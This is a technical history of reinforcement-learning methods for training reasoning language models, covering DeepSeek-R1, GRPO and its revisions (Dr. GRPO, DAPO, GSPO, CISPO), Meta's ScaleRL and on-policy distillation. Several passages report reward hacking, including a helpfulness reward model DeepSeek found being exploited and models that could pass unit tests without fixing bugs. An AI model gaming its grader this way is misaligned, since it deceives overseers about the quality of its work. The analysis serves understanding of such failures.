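In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI credited the model's ability to large-scale reinforcement learning but didn't publish the algorithm, the reward or the data. Competitors couldn't copy the method, but they learned that it worked at scale and had scores to aim for. In January 2025, DeepSeek claimed in the abstract of *DeepSeek-R1* that its model performed comparably to the December 2024 version of o1.

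Ai2 published the first detailed American account in November 2024. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then a stage they named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The last stage used PPO to train the model on questions from GSM8K and MATH and on instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit.

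The effect was clearest in mathematics. The largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, scored 63.4 per cent on MATH after fine-tuning and 59.9 after DPO. The verifiable-reward stage raised the score to 67.3. The average across all tests rose by only about one point, from 79.6 to 80.7, and the coding scores fell slightly.

Lambert and colleagues credit earlier work that had used the same idea for mathematics alone, so their contribution was the name, a wider range of tasks and a complete public release. Nothing in the record suggests that DeepSeek took the idea from them. According to the contributor notes in *DeepSeek-R1*, Junxiao Song, who proposed GRPO, also introduced rule-based rewards for mathematics at DeepSeek, and the company's researchers were already checking answers by rule in *DeepSeekMath*. Ai2 did draw on Chinese work elsewhere in its recipe, since two of the preference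 datasets it released with Tülu 3 have UltraFeedback in their names.

### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning from a base model

DeepSeek trained R1 as the product and R1-Zero as something closer to an experiment. For R1-Zero, the researchers applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model. They skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human examples would limit the kinds of reasoning the model could develop.

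DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and to following this format. A program checked accuracy by comparing mathematics answers with known results and running code on a set of tests. The reward did not score the reasoning itself.

Each update used 32 questions with 16 answers each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 updates. The drift penalty was very weak because its coefficient, β, was 0.001, one-fortieth of its value in *DeepSeekMath*, and the researchers replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 updates. The penalty could slow the policy's drift but couldn't keep it near the starting model, which InstructGPT's penalty was meant to do.

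Guo and colleagues tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. The base model solved 15.6 per cent of the problems. After training, R1-Zero solved 71.0 per cent according to the first version of the paper, from January 2025, and 77.9 per cent according to the current version. Taking the majority answer from 16 attempts raised the score to 86.7 per cent.

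R1-Zero's answers also grew longer during training. The model began to check its own work and try other approaches, and a set of words associated with this, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as frequent. Guo and colleagues present this as behaviour that emerged from the reward alone, but their description of the base model makes that less certain. They write that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore a significant volume of worked reasoning. It also contained web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add such text on purpose, but R1-Zero may still have picked up habits from American models before reinforcement learning began. Even this unusually clean experiment can't separate the effects of GRPO and the reward from those of the web data.

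### Why DeepSeek avoided reward models, and what rules miss

Guo and colleagues did not use neural reward models, whether outcome or process, for the reasoning tasks because they had observed that such models are "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning", and because retraining them to keep up with the policy takes computing power and complicates the system. InternLM2's developers had accepted this extra work and patched their reward model after every round, while DeepSeek avoided it by choosing tasks that didn't need a neural reward model.

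Verifiable rewards limit training to tasks whose answers can be checked. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, lists 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 competition programming problems, 8,000 bug-fixing problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to tell whether they are correct.

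A rule can also reward the wrong thing. A model that guesses at random 16 times on a science question with four options will be right about four times, and GRPO will reinforce those four answers along with whatever reasoning came before them. The bug-fixing problems came with unit tests that the repaired code had to pass, and a model that could read the tests might write code that passes them without fixing the bug.

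R1's opportunities to cheat were also limited because it couldn't use tools during this training. It wrote an answer, which a separate program graded, and it couldn't open a file of solutions or edit the grader. Clean behaviour in this training would therefore be weak evidence of how the same model behaves in an environment with files and tools, where evaluators later measured R1-Zero's exploit rate.

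### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, and the model was poor at general writing. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages, alternating between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues give the model's scores after each stage, including on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and ArenaHard, which uses GPT-4 to judge answers to general requests.

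| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces rating | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | GRPO on the base model, rule-based rewards | 77.9 | 1444 | 53.6 |
| R1-Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples | 59.0 | 1534 | 77.0 |
| R1-Dev2 | GRPO, rule-based rewards | 74.0 | 1687 | 73.2 |
| R1-Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 1746 | 75.6 |
| R1 | GRPO, rules and reward models | 79.8 | 2029 | 92.3 |

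The readable examples began as R1-Zero's solutions. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. Fine-tuning on these examples made the model much more pleasant to use but lowered its AIME score by 19 points. The next stage recovered most of that loss. It also rewarded the model for the share of its reasoning written in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, this language reward slightly lowered coding performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable text.

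For the third stage, DeepSeek had R1-Dev2 answer questions and kept about 600,000 correct solutions, then added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks. According to the supplement, DeepSeek used this data to fine-tune DeepSeek-V3-Base, not R1-Dev2. The final model therefore gained the benefit of the earlier reinforcement learning through R1-Dev2's written solutions, not its weights, which is distillation within a single company.

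The last stage used reward models again. Rules graded the reasoning tasks as before, while two reward models scored general requests, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner, and matched the lengths of winners and losers so that the reward model wouldn't simply favour long answers. GPT-4 had also served as the judge in UltraFeedback. If R1's reinforcement learning taught it to please users, it most likely did so at this stage, because the rules for reasoning tasks gave no credit for pleasing the user.

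DeepSeek found that this reward model was being exploited. The supplement shows a run of about 700 steps in which the helpfulness score keeps rising while performance on Codeforces problems falls. When training R1 itself, DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that more steps with them may lead to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, instead explains the order by saying that preference rewards are feasible only once the earlier stages have made the model's reasoning robust. The two explanations are compatible, but a published measurement supports only the first.

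The ArenaHard score rose by almost 17 points in this stage, but part of that gain may come from how the training pairs were graded. DeepSeek-V3 judged them with a prompt in ArenaHard's format, so the reward model learned to predict verdicts much like those the benchmark measures. The gain is therefore weak evidence that users preferred the final model, though they may well have.

### GRPO against PPO

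Many developers had adopted GRPO by the time the *Nature* version of the R1 paper appeared in September 2025. Its supplement offers some evidence on whether R1 had depended on GRPO, comparing the method with PPO on MATH using a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. GRPO did considerably better when PPO used its usual settings, but PPO nearly matched it after the researchers changed one setting.

The setting λ controls how much the final reward directly affects earlier tokens in an answer. When the only reward comes at the end, its direct weight on a token k places earlier is λ to the power k. At the common value of 0.95, this is 0.6 per cent for a token 100 places from the end, so the training signal for the early steps of a long solution comes almost entirely from the critic's predictions. When λ is 1, the reward has full weight on every token and the critic only supplies the baseline, as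 the group average does in GRPO.

DeepSeek still preferred GRPO because PPO needs both this tuning and memory for a critic. In the supplement, DeepSeek also argues that a critic has trouble predicting the outcome of long reasoning from a partial answer, since the model may later revise what it wrote. It adds that PPO applies its drift penalty to each token, so the total penalty grows with the length of the answer, which may discourage longer reasoning.

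The clip, PPO's best-known feature, did little in R1. Schulman and colleagues had suggested ε = 0.2, but Guo and colleagues set it to 10 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage, which limits ρ to between −9 and 11. Since ρ is a ratio of probabilities and can't be negative, only the upper limit matters, and a token can become 11 times as likely before the objective goes flat. Guo and colleagues explain that a tighter limit cut off the learning signal for too many tokens, while a looser one risked instability.

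DeepSeek invented GRPO, yet its own comparison, on one task, found the two optimizers nearly equal. That result and Open-Reasoner-Zero's replication with plain PPO both support the view that GRPO was convenient for R1 but not essential. But DeepSeek compared only accuracy, and optimizers with equal accuracy could still differ in how readily a model learns to exploit its grader.

### Kimi k1.5 and the reception of R1

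In January 2025, the same month as DeepSeek's report, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI published a report on its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5. Moonshot had also scaled up reinforcement learning without a critic or a process reward model. The two reports came out too close together for either team to have learned this from the other's. Both companies had seen o1 and had access to the same literature on graders and policy gradients, so the similarity of their recipes is not good evidence of copying.

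Other developers could afford to try to match R1. According to the supplement, training R1-Zero and R1 and creating the fine-tuning data took 147,000 GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. That figure excludes the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3-Base, but many developers had base models of their own or could download one. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) quotes Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face as saying that R1 had "kick-started a revolution", and reports that by September 2025 researchers were applying R1's methods to existing language models and trying to extend them beyond mathematics and code.

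## 2025–2026: Western developers adopt GRPO, and both sides revise it

Within a year of R1's release, developers in France and the United States had reported using GRPO to train their own models, though few used it exactly as DeepSeek had published it. Researchers in several countries found faults in its averaging and clipping, and other developers adopted their fixes within months. By October 2025, a group at Meta had built a training recipe largely from Chinese techniques. In 2026, DeepSeek replaced one stage of its own recipe with a technique it credited partly to an American start-up.

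### The adopters' own reports

Mistral's report *Magistral* (2025) names GRPO as the algorithm used to train the French company's first reasoning models, Magistral Medium and Magistral Small. It also credits DeepSeek with showing how to train reasoning models with verifiable rewards at scale. Mistral adopted DeepSeek's algorithm and type of reward, but wrote its own training software and trained Magistral Medium without any text from existing reasoning models.

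Mistral started with 699,000 mathematics problems and kept 38,000, after removing those that a program couldn't check and those that its models solved too easily or not at all. An answer in the required format earned a reward of 0.1, plus 0.9 if it was correct. In early experiments the models often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words, much as R1-Zero had switched between languages, so Mistral added 0.1 for keeping to one language. Mistral says it didn't use R1's outputs, so the mixing may well have arisen because the rewards in both recipes didn't depend on language. If so, it is a harmless example of a shared method producing the same fault in a Chinese model and a Western one. However, both developers had also pretrained on multilingual text.

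According to *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral also trained its next small reasoning models with GRPO in two stages, following the Magistral recipe. The evidence for its newest model, Mistral Large 4, is weaker. Mistral opened a preview on 6 October 2026, and Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reports that the weights are due on 27 October. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* quotes Mistral as saying that the reinforcement learning run is "still in flight", but the quotation doesn't identify an optimizer. GRPO or a descendant is likely, given the company's record, but this is an inference.

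American developers combined GRPO with different data and starting models:

- Microsoft named GRPO in its April 2025 report on Phi-4-reasoning-plus. It ran the algorithm briefly, on about 6,000 mathematics problems, after fine-tuning on reasoning text from OpenAI's o3-mini.
- Nvidia used GRPO for the largest of its Llama-Nemotron models, which it had built from Meta's Llama and fine-tuned partly on R1's outputs.
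- Prime Intellect, a start-up, trained INTELLECT-2 with a modified GRPO on computers scattered around the world. Its starting model was Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which already had reasoning training.
- Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on its own base model, with a version of GRPO that includes several of the repairs described below.

All four developers adopted GRPO, but Nvidia also trained its model on text from DeepSeek, and Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-2 on an Alibaba model. If INTELLECT-2 and one of Alibaba's Qwen models shared a flaw, the starting model could explain it as well as GRPO could.

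### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have disclosed

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) cites OpenAI as reporting a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to its successor, o3. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has named the optimizer it uses to train its current models.

Google has said more about its open models than about Gemini. Its 2025 report on Gemma 3 names three reinforcement learning methods, BOND, WARM and WARP, all developed by its own researchers. This shows that at least one large Western laboratory was using alternatives to GRPO after R1 came out, though it doesn't show what Google uses for Gemini.

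### Dr. GRPO and the two divisions

GRPO divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length and each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In March 2025, researchers at Sea AI Lab and two universities in Singapore argued that both divisions distort training, and proposed a version without them called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". Singapore is neither Chinese nor Western in this comparison, but developers on both sides read the paper.

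Leaving out the clip, GRPO multiplies each token's gradient by

(1/|y_i|) · (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where |y_i| is the number of tokens in the answer. Dr. GRPO multiplies it by

(1/L) · (r_i − mean(r)),

where L is a constant, the same for every answer.

Dividing by length reduces the per-token penalty for long wrong answers, so the policy can learn to make wrong answers longer. Some of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers may reflect this effect and not better reasoning. Among correct answers, dividing by length favours shorter ones.

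Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes extra weight. With the division, a right answer has an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one right out of eight, and 1 if four are right. Without the division, those advantages are 0.875 and 0.5. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the rarer success still counts for more, but 1.75 times as much instead of 2.65 times. This should somewhat weaken the reinforcement of rare tricks that fool the grader.

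Dividing by the standard deviation seems to matter little for accuracy. Khatri and colleagues compared GRPO's version with Dr. GRPO's and with a third that divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and all three performed about equally well. They chose the third because it was marginally better. They didn't measure whether the versions differ in how readily a model learns to cheat.

### DAPO

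DAPO, which researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University also published in March 2025, combines several fixes to GRPO. Mistral adopted most of them within three months.

GRPO inherited PPO's clip, which restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the objective goes flat, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. Likely tokens therefore keep gaining probability while unlikely ones lag behind, until the policy gives almost the same answer every time. Researchers call this entropy collapse. It is especially bad for GRPO, which learns from differences between the answers in a group and has nothing to learn from when they are identical.

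DAPO gives the clip separate lower and upper limits:

clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high), with ε_low = 0.2 and ε_high = 0.28.

The unlikely token can now rise to 0.0128, and such small gains compound. If a token hit its limit in ten successive batches, it would become 6 times as likely under the old limit and almost 12 times as likely under the new one. *Magistral* reports that careful tuning of the upper limit was crucial to stability, and Mistral moved it between 0.26 and 0.28 during training to keep the variety of answers steady.

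The model learns nothing from groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, and groups with only right answers become more common as it improves. As a second repair, DAPO therefore discards both kinds of group and samples new questions until the batch is full.

Third, DAPO averages over all the tokens in a group at once. GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers:

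(1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t [ … ].

DAPO replaces the two averages with one:

(1/Σ_i |y_i|) Σ_i Σ_t [ … ].

Every token in the group now has the same weight, however long its answer is. This addresses the same length bias that Dr. GRPO does.

The ByteDance group tested DAPO on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and reached 50 points on AIME 2024. Plain GRPO reached 30 in the group's own setup. DeepSeek had earlier reached 47 on the same base model, with twice as many training steps. The 20-point gain over plain GRPO is more convincing than the three-point lead over DeepSeek, which amounts to about one of the test's 30 problems.

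DAPO also drops the drift penalty. Mistral dropped it too, finding that the policy moved far from its starting model anyway and that keeping a copy of the starting model in memory wasn't worth the computing resources. OpenAI had used the penalty partly to keep InstructGPT from exploiting its reward model, a risk that is smaller when a program checks the answers. By mid-2025, developers on both sides had removed one of the older safeguards against reward hacking. None of them published a test of whether removing it made models cheat more.

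### GSPO

Many large models need further repairs because they use a mixture-of-experts design. Such a model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. A small change in the weights can send a token to different experts and abruptly change its probability. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes two revisions of GRPO, GSPO and CISPO, to this problem. Both came from organisations training very large mixture-of-experts models, where the ratio ρ for a single token had become unstable.

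Alibaba's Qwen team proposed the first of these revisions in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025). The grader scores a whole answer, the team argued, so the algorithm should also measure how far the policy has moved on the whole answer. GSPO replaces the token ratios with

s_i = [ π(y_i | x) / π_old(y_i | x) ]^(1/|y_i|),

where π_old is the policy that wrote the answer, and then maximises the average of

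min( s_i·A_i, clip(s_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A_i ).

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so s_i is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If an update makes every token in a 1,000-token answer 1 per cent more likely, the whole answer becomes about 21,000 times as likely, but s_i is only 1.01. Without the exponent, a few tokens could change the ratio drastically, and long and short answers would need different limits.

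GSPO keeps or clips whole answers. Suppose one token in a 100-token answer doubles in probability and nothing else changes. That token's ratio is 2, well past GRPO's limit, but s_i is only 1.007, so the limits on s_i have to be far tighter than PPO's 0.2 to have any effect.

*HISPO* (2026) points out that this design gives every token in an answer the same correction factor, so the algorithm can't treat one stage of a long chain of reasoning differently from another. There is also some doubt about why GSPO works. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes training a mixture-of-experts Qwen3 model on mathematics with two variants of GSPO. One multiplied each answer's gradient by s_i, and the other used s_i only to decide which answers to clip. Their learning curves mostly overlapped. This is a preliminary test on one model, but it suggests that GSPO's benefit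 comes from clipping whole answers and that reweighting their gradients is unnecessary.

### CISPO

MiniMax, a Shanghai company, had a different problem with clipping when it trained its M1 model. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that GRPO failed to bring out long chains of reasoning, and that controlled tests pointed to clipping as the main cause. The base model gave low probabilities to words such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait", which mark a change of direction in the reasoning. When one of these words appeared in a successful answer, the first update raised its probability sharply, past the clipping limit. The objective was flat beyond that limit, so the word contributed nothing to later updates on that batch. MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates per batch, so a word could miss most of them. The company tried DAPO's higher limit but found it less effective in this setup.

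CISPO, MiniMax's solution, clips the weight on a token's gradient and never removes the gradient itself. It maximises

(1/Σ_i |y_i|) Σ_i Σ_t sg(ρ̂)·A_i·log π(token), with ρ̂ = clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high).

The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means the software treats ρ̂ as a fixed number. Apart from that weight, this is the REINFORCE formula of 1992 with GRPO's advantage and DAPO's averaging.

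Suppose "Wait" has risen from 0.01 to 0.03 and has a positive advantage. Its ratio is 3, so GRPO and DAPO give it a weight of zero for the rest of the batch. If the upper limit on ρ̂ is 2, CISPO gives it a weight of 2, so the word keeps gaining probability, though more slowly than it would without clipping. In its experiments, MiniMax set no effective lower limit and tuned only the upper one. Clipping biases the gradient slightly, which MiniMax accepted in return for smaller fluctuations.

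When MiniMax tested CISPO on Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO's mathematics problems, CISPO matched DAPO's score on AIME 2024 in half the training steps. DAPO's developers had claimed a similar advantage over DeepSeek's run. In both cases the new method's developers ran the comparison, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. MiniMax went on to use an adapted CISPO in training its later models, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

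### Meta's ScaleRL study

Khatri and colleagues at Meta and several universities provided an outside test in October 2025, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare reinforcement learning recipes. Most comparisons trained a dense model (one without separate experts) of 8 billion parameters on Polaris-53K, a set of mathematics problems published on the site of a University of Hong Kong research group. Each update used 48 problems with 16 answers each. The researchers held back 1,000 problems and measured the model's success on them every 100 steps.

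Short experiments can mislead, because a method that learns quickly may also stop improving early. Khatri and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to each run:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R(C) is the success rate after an amount of compute C, R₀ is the rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain. B sets the steepness of the curve. At three times C_mid, a run has made 75 per cent of its total gain if B is 1 and 90 per cent if B is 2. Two recipes can differ in their ceiling, their efficiency or both.

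The researchers started with a version of GRPO that had DAPO's asymmetric clip and no drift penalty, then changed one feature at a time. Replacing the DAPO loss with either GSPO or CISPO made the ceiling much higher, and CISPO did slightly better than GSPO late in training. Switching the model's output layer to 32-bit arithmetic, another idea from MiniMax, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Most other choices affected efficiency more than the ceiling.

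Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The differences were smaller this time, so the effect of a repair depends on which others are already in use. With everything else in place, going back to DAPO's loss left the ceiling about the same and lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. CISPO was more efficient and less sensitive to its clipping limit, but a carefully tuned DAPO could reach about the same ceiling.

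In the largest run, the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the results of the second half. The recipe also worked on Llama 4 Scout, Meta's mixture-of-experts model. Scout outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

A ranking of methods by their fitted ceilings depends partly on the choice of curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the fitted curve flattens only late in training, beyond the budget of most developers, and that several later studies instead fit a straight line against the logarithm of compute. A straight line has no ceiling, yet both forms matched the observed data very well. Predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute for mathematics, and less so for coding and planning.

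ScaleRL combines existing methods, which Khatri and colleagues credit to their sources, and introduces no new algorithm. The loss and the 32-bit output layer come from MiniMax, and the averaging follows DAPO. A rule for retiring problems that the model solves at least 90 per cent of the time comes from the Polaris project. The researchers cut off overlong reasoning as Alibaba and Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, had done. PipelineRL, a system that sends new weights to the machines writing answers without stopping them, came from a separate group, and Mistral had used it for Magistral.

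The study shows that people at Meta tested CISPO, a Chinese algorithm, at great expense and preferred it, but it does not show that any Meta product depends on the algorithm. The study also helped CISPO's reputation. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites the Meta result when it describes CISPO, and *RLAX* (2025), which describes training software for Google's TPU chips, lists CISPO among the methods the software can implement.

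### When generation and training software disagree

The gain from 32-bit arithmetic points to a problem that developers in both countries worked on in 2025. Reinforcement learning usually uses two programs. One writes answers as fast as possible, and the other computes gradients and updates the weights. Both run the same model, but they do the arithmetic differently, so rounding leads them to assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

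Such differences can trigger the clip even when the policy hasn't changed. Suppose the generating program gave a token a probability of 0.010 and the training program calculates 0.014. The ratio is then 1.4 before any update. With an upper limit of 1.2 and a positive advantage, GRPO would ignore the token.

In June 2025, *MiniMax-M1* described a mismatch severe enough to stop the reward from rising. MiniMax traced it to very large values in the model's output layer, which turns internal numbers into word probabilities. Calculating that layer with 32-bit numbers raised the correlation between the two programs' probabilities from about 0.9 to about 0.99, and training then worked.

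In August, researchers in the United States published a correction that leaves the arithmetic alone. Truncated importance sampling multiplies each token's gradient by

min( π_train / π_gen, c ),

where π_train and π_gen are the two programs' probabilities and c is a cap. A token that the generating program produced too often gets less weight, and one that it produced too rarely gets more, up to the cap. Ai2 used this correction for Olmo 3. In September the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab showed how to make the generating program return the same result regardless of how many requests it processes at once, which removes one source of the discrepancy.

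The Meta group combined ideas from both countries. It took the 32-bit output layer from MiniMax, cited Thinking Machines on the cause of the mismatch, and used the generating program's probabilities in the ratio. MiniMax had not seen the problem in smaller dense models, but Khatri and colleagues got a large gain from the 32-bit layer on a dense model with 8 billion parameters, at least before they adopted the rest of ScaleRL. They suggest that GRPO- and DAPO-style losses are especially vulnerable to these numerical errors.

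The Chinese company Xiaomi then revised the method for its MiMo-V2-Flash model. It weighted each token by the ratio of the probabilities the two programs assigned to it, and discarded tokens for which the two differed greatly. It also recorded which experts each token passed through during generation and made the training program use the same ones.

Mistral and DeepSeek also dealt with similar engineering problems, with no sign that either borrowed from the other. Short answers finish sooner than long ones, so a poorly designed system trains on too many of them. Mistral designed its generators to avoid this. DeepSeek faced a version of the problem when hardware failures interrupted long answers. Restarting them from scratch would favour short answers, which are more likely to finish without interruption. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that the company therefore saves each token as the model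 generates it and resumes from the last saved token.

### On-policy distillation

In ordinary distillation, a student model trains only on text that a teacher model has written, so it may not learn to recover from mistakes in its own answers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer, and the teacher calculates the probability it would have given each token.

The difference between the two models acts as a reward for every token:

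log [ π_teacher(token) / π_student(token) ].

If the student gave its token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the result is −1.61 and training makes the token less likely. GRPO applies one score to the whole answer, whereas this method scores each token by comparing the teacher's probability with the student's. The developer needs a good teacher model but doesn't need answers that can be checked.

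The idea appeared in two papers in 2023, one from Google DeepMind and one from researchers at Tsinghua University and Microsoft, so it began on the Chinese and Western sides at the same time, and partly in collaboration. Alibaba used it in May 2025 to train its smaller Qwen3 models from larger ones. Alibaba reported that an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored higher on AIME 2024 than one trained with reinforcement learning (74.4 against 67.6) and needed about a tenth of the GPU-hours. That October, Thinking Machines published its own account, which built on Alibaba's result and tested the method with Qwen models.

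Chinese developers then extended the method. Training a model in one domain, such as mathematics, coding or conversation, often makes it worse in another. Xiaomi trained a separate specialist model for each domain and used all of them as teachers for a single student. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that Xiaomi's recipe can also combine the teachers' token rewards with ordinary rewards for correct answers. The survey groups Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 with this work.

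DeepSeek went furthest. Its earlier recipe ended with a reinforcement learning stage that mixed many kinds of task, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports that on-policy distillation has entirely replaced it. The report cites the Tsinghua paper and the Thinking Machines article. More than ten specialists teach the final model, which minimises

Σ_i w_i · KL( π_student ‖ π_i ),

where π_i is specialist i and w_i is its weight.

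DeepSeek calculates each KL divergence over the complete vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, whereas earlier developers had usually estimated it from the one token that the student generated. For example, with a vocabulary of three tokens, the student might assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the teacher 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The divergence would be 0.11, but an estimate from a single token would be −0.34, 0.69 or 0, depending on which one the student generated. Such estimates average out to the right value but vary a great deal, and DeepSeek found that this variation often made training unstable.

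DeepSeek still used GRPO to train the specialists. If a specialist learned to exploit its grader, the student could learn the same behavior, since it is rewarded for agreeing with the specialist token by token. The final model might then have a fault that GRPO produced, even though its last stage of training had no grader to exploit.

### Shared code

Much of this borrowing happened through software. ByteDance helped develop verl, an open library for reinforcement learning. DAPO's developers built their method on verl and released their code and data. Hugging Face's TRL, which began as a PPO library, now offers GRPO and several of its revisions. A small team can switch between these revisions by editing a setting, without reading the papers.

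Developers who use a shared training library also get its default settings, which don't suit every model. MiniMax found that the verl library's defaults for the AdamW optimizer could stop training from converging. AdamW divides each gradient by its recent typical size plus a small constant, to prevent division by zero. In verl that constant was 10⁻⁸, but most of the gradients in MiniMax's M1 model were smaller than 10⁻¹⁴. A steady gradient of 10⁻¹⁴ would then produce about a millionth of the intended step. MiniMax reduced the constant to 10⁻¹⁵, which raises that step to about 91 per cent of its intended size. Developers who don't check such defaults can end up with models that share a defect.

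### Who adopted what

The table grades only the evidence that a developer used a method. It omits OpenAI and Anthropic, and does not list Google as an adopter, because none of the three has published evidence of using any of the Chinese methods in its commercial models.

| Method | Origin | Adopter | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | DeepSeek, 2024 | Mistral (Magistral, Ministral 3) | Technical report |
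| GRPO | DeepSeek, 2024 | Microsoft (Phi-4-reasoning-plus), Nvidia (Llama-Nemotron), Prime Intellect (INTELLECT-2), Ai2 (Olmo 3) | Technical report |
| GRPO or a descendant | DeepSeek, 2024 | Mistral (Mistral Large 4) | Inference |
| GRPO and several revisions | China and Singapore, 2024–2025 | Hugging Face (TRL) | Released code, not tied to a model |
| Dr. GRPO's changes | Sea AI Lab and universities, Singapore, 2025 | Ai2 (Olmo 3) | Technical report |
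| DAPO's asymmetric clip | ByteDance and Tsinghua, 2025 | Mistral (Magistral), Ai2 (Olmo 3) | Technical report |
| GSPO | Alibaba, 2025 | Meta researchers, who tested it and preferred CISPO | Staff research paper |
| CISPO and the 32-bit output layer | MiniMax, 2025 | Meta researchers (ScaleRL) | Staff research paper |
| Truncated importance sampling between programs | Researchers in the United States, 2025 | Ai2 (Olmo 3) | Technical report |
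| On-policy distillation | Google DeepMind; Tsinghua and Microsoft, 2023 | Alibaba (Qwen3), Xiaomi (MiMo-V2-Flash), DeepSeek (DeepSeek-V4), Nvidia (Nemotron-Cascade 2) | Technical report |

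## 2025–2026: AI judges, purchased training environments and copied outputs

The revisions of GRPO changed how a score alters the model, but training still requires a way to produce the score. A program can check a sum or run tests, but it can't determine whether medical advice is sound or a slide deck is clear. For such tasks, developers in China and the West used language models as judges and published their methods. Rewards also spread in two less documented ways. American companies sell Chinese developers training tasks with graders attached, and Chinese developers train their models on answers from American models.

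### Written principles, from Anthropic to DeepSeek-V3

In December 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method that uses a language model and a short list of written principles to replace many human comparisons. The model reads a prompt, two answers and one of the principles, then chooses the answer that fits the principle better. Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices, much as OpenAI had trained one on its contractors' choices. The principles covered harmlessness, and people still compared answers for helpfulness.

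DeepSeek's December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3 names the constitutional approach as its method for tasks that a fixed rule can't grade. DeepSeek-V3 judged answers itself, and its votes served as training feedback. Naming the method is the strongest grade of evidence for adoption, but the report doesn't list the principles, so DeepSeek borrowed Anthropic's procedure but may have applied quite different values. The report also describes a reward model that learned to write out its reasoning before giving a score, which DeepSeek says reduced the risk of reward hacking on some tasks.

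### DeepSeek's self-principled critique tuning

In April 2025, researchers at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University went further and had the judge write its own principles for each question. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) credits Constitutional AI with the idea of guiding a model by principles. Wang is Peiyi Wang, the first author of Math-Shepherd. An ordinary reward model reads an answer and outputs one number, whereas this judge writes the principles, critiques each answer against them, and then scores each one from 1 to 10.

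A preliminary experiment suggested that principles help only if they are good. The researchers had GPT-4o write principles and kept those that had led it to the correct verdict. With no principles, Google's open model Gemma-2-27B picked the better answer in 59.1 per cent of difficult chat comparisons. This rose to 64.0 per cent with principles it wrote itself and 68.0 per cent with the ones selected from GPT-4o. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own unselected principles, scoring 75.9 per cent with them and 76.1 per cent without.

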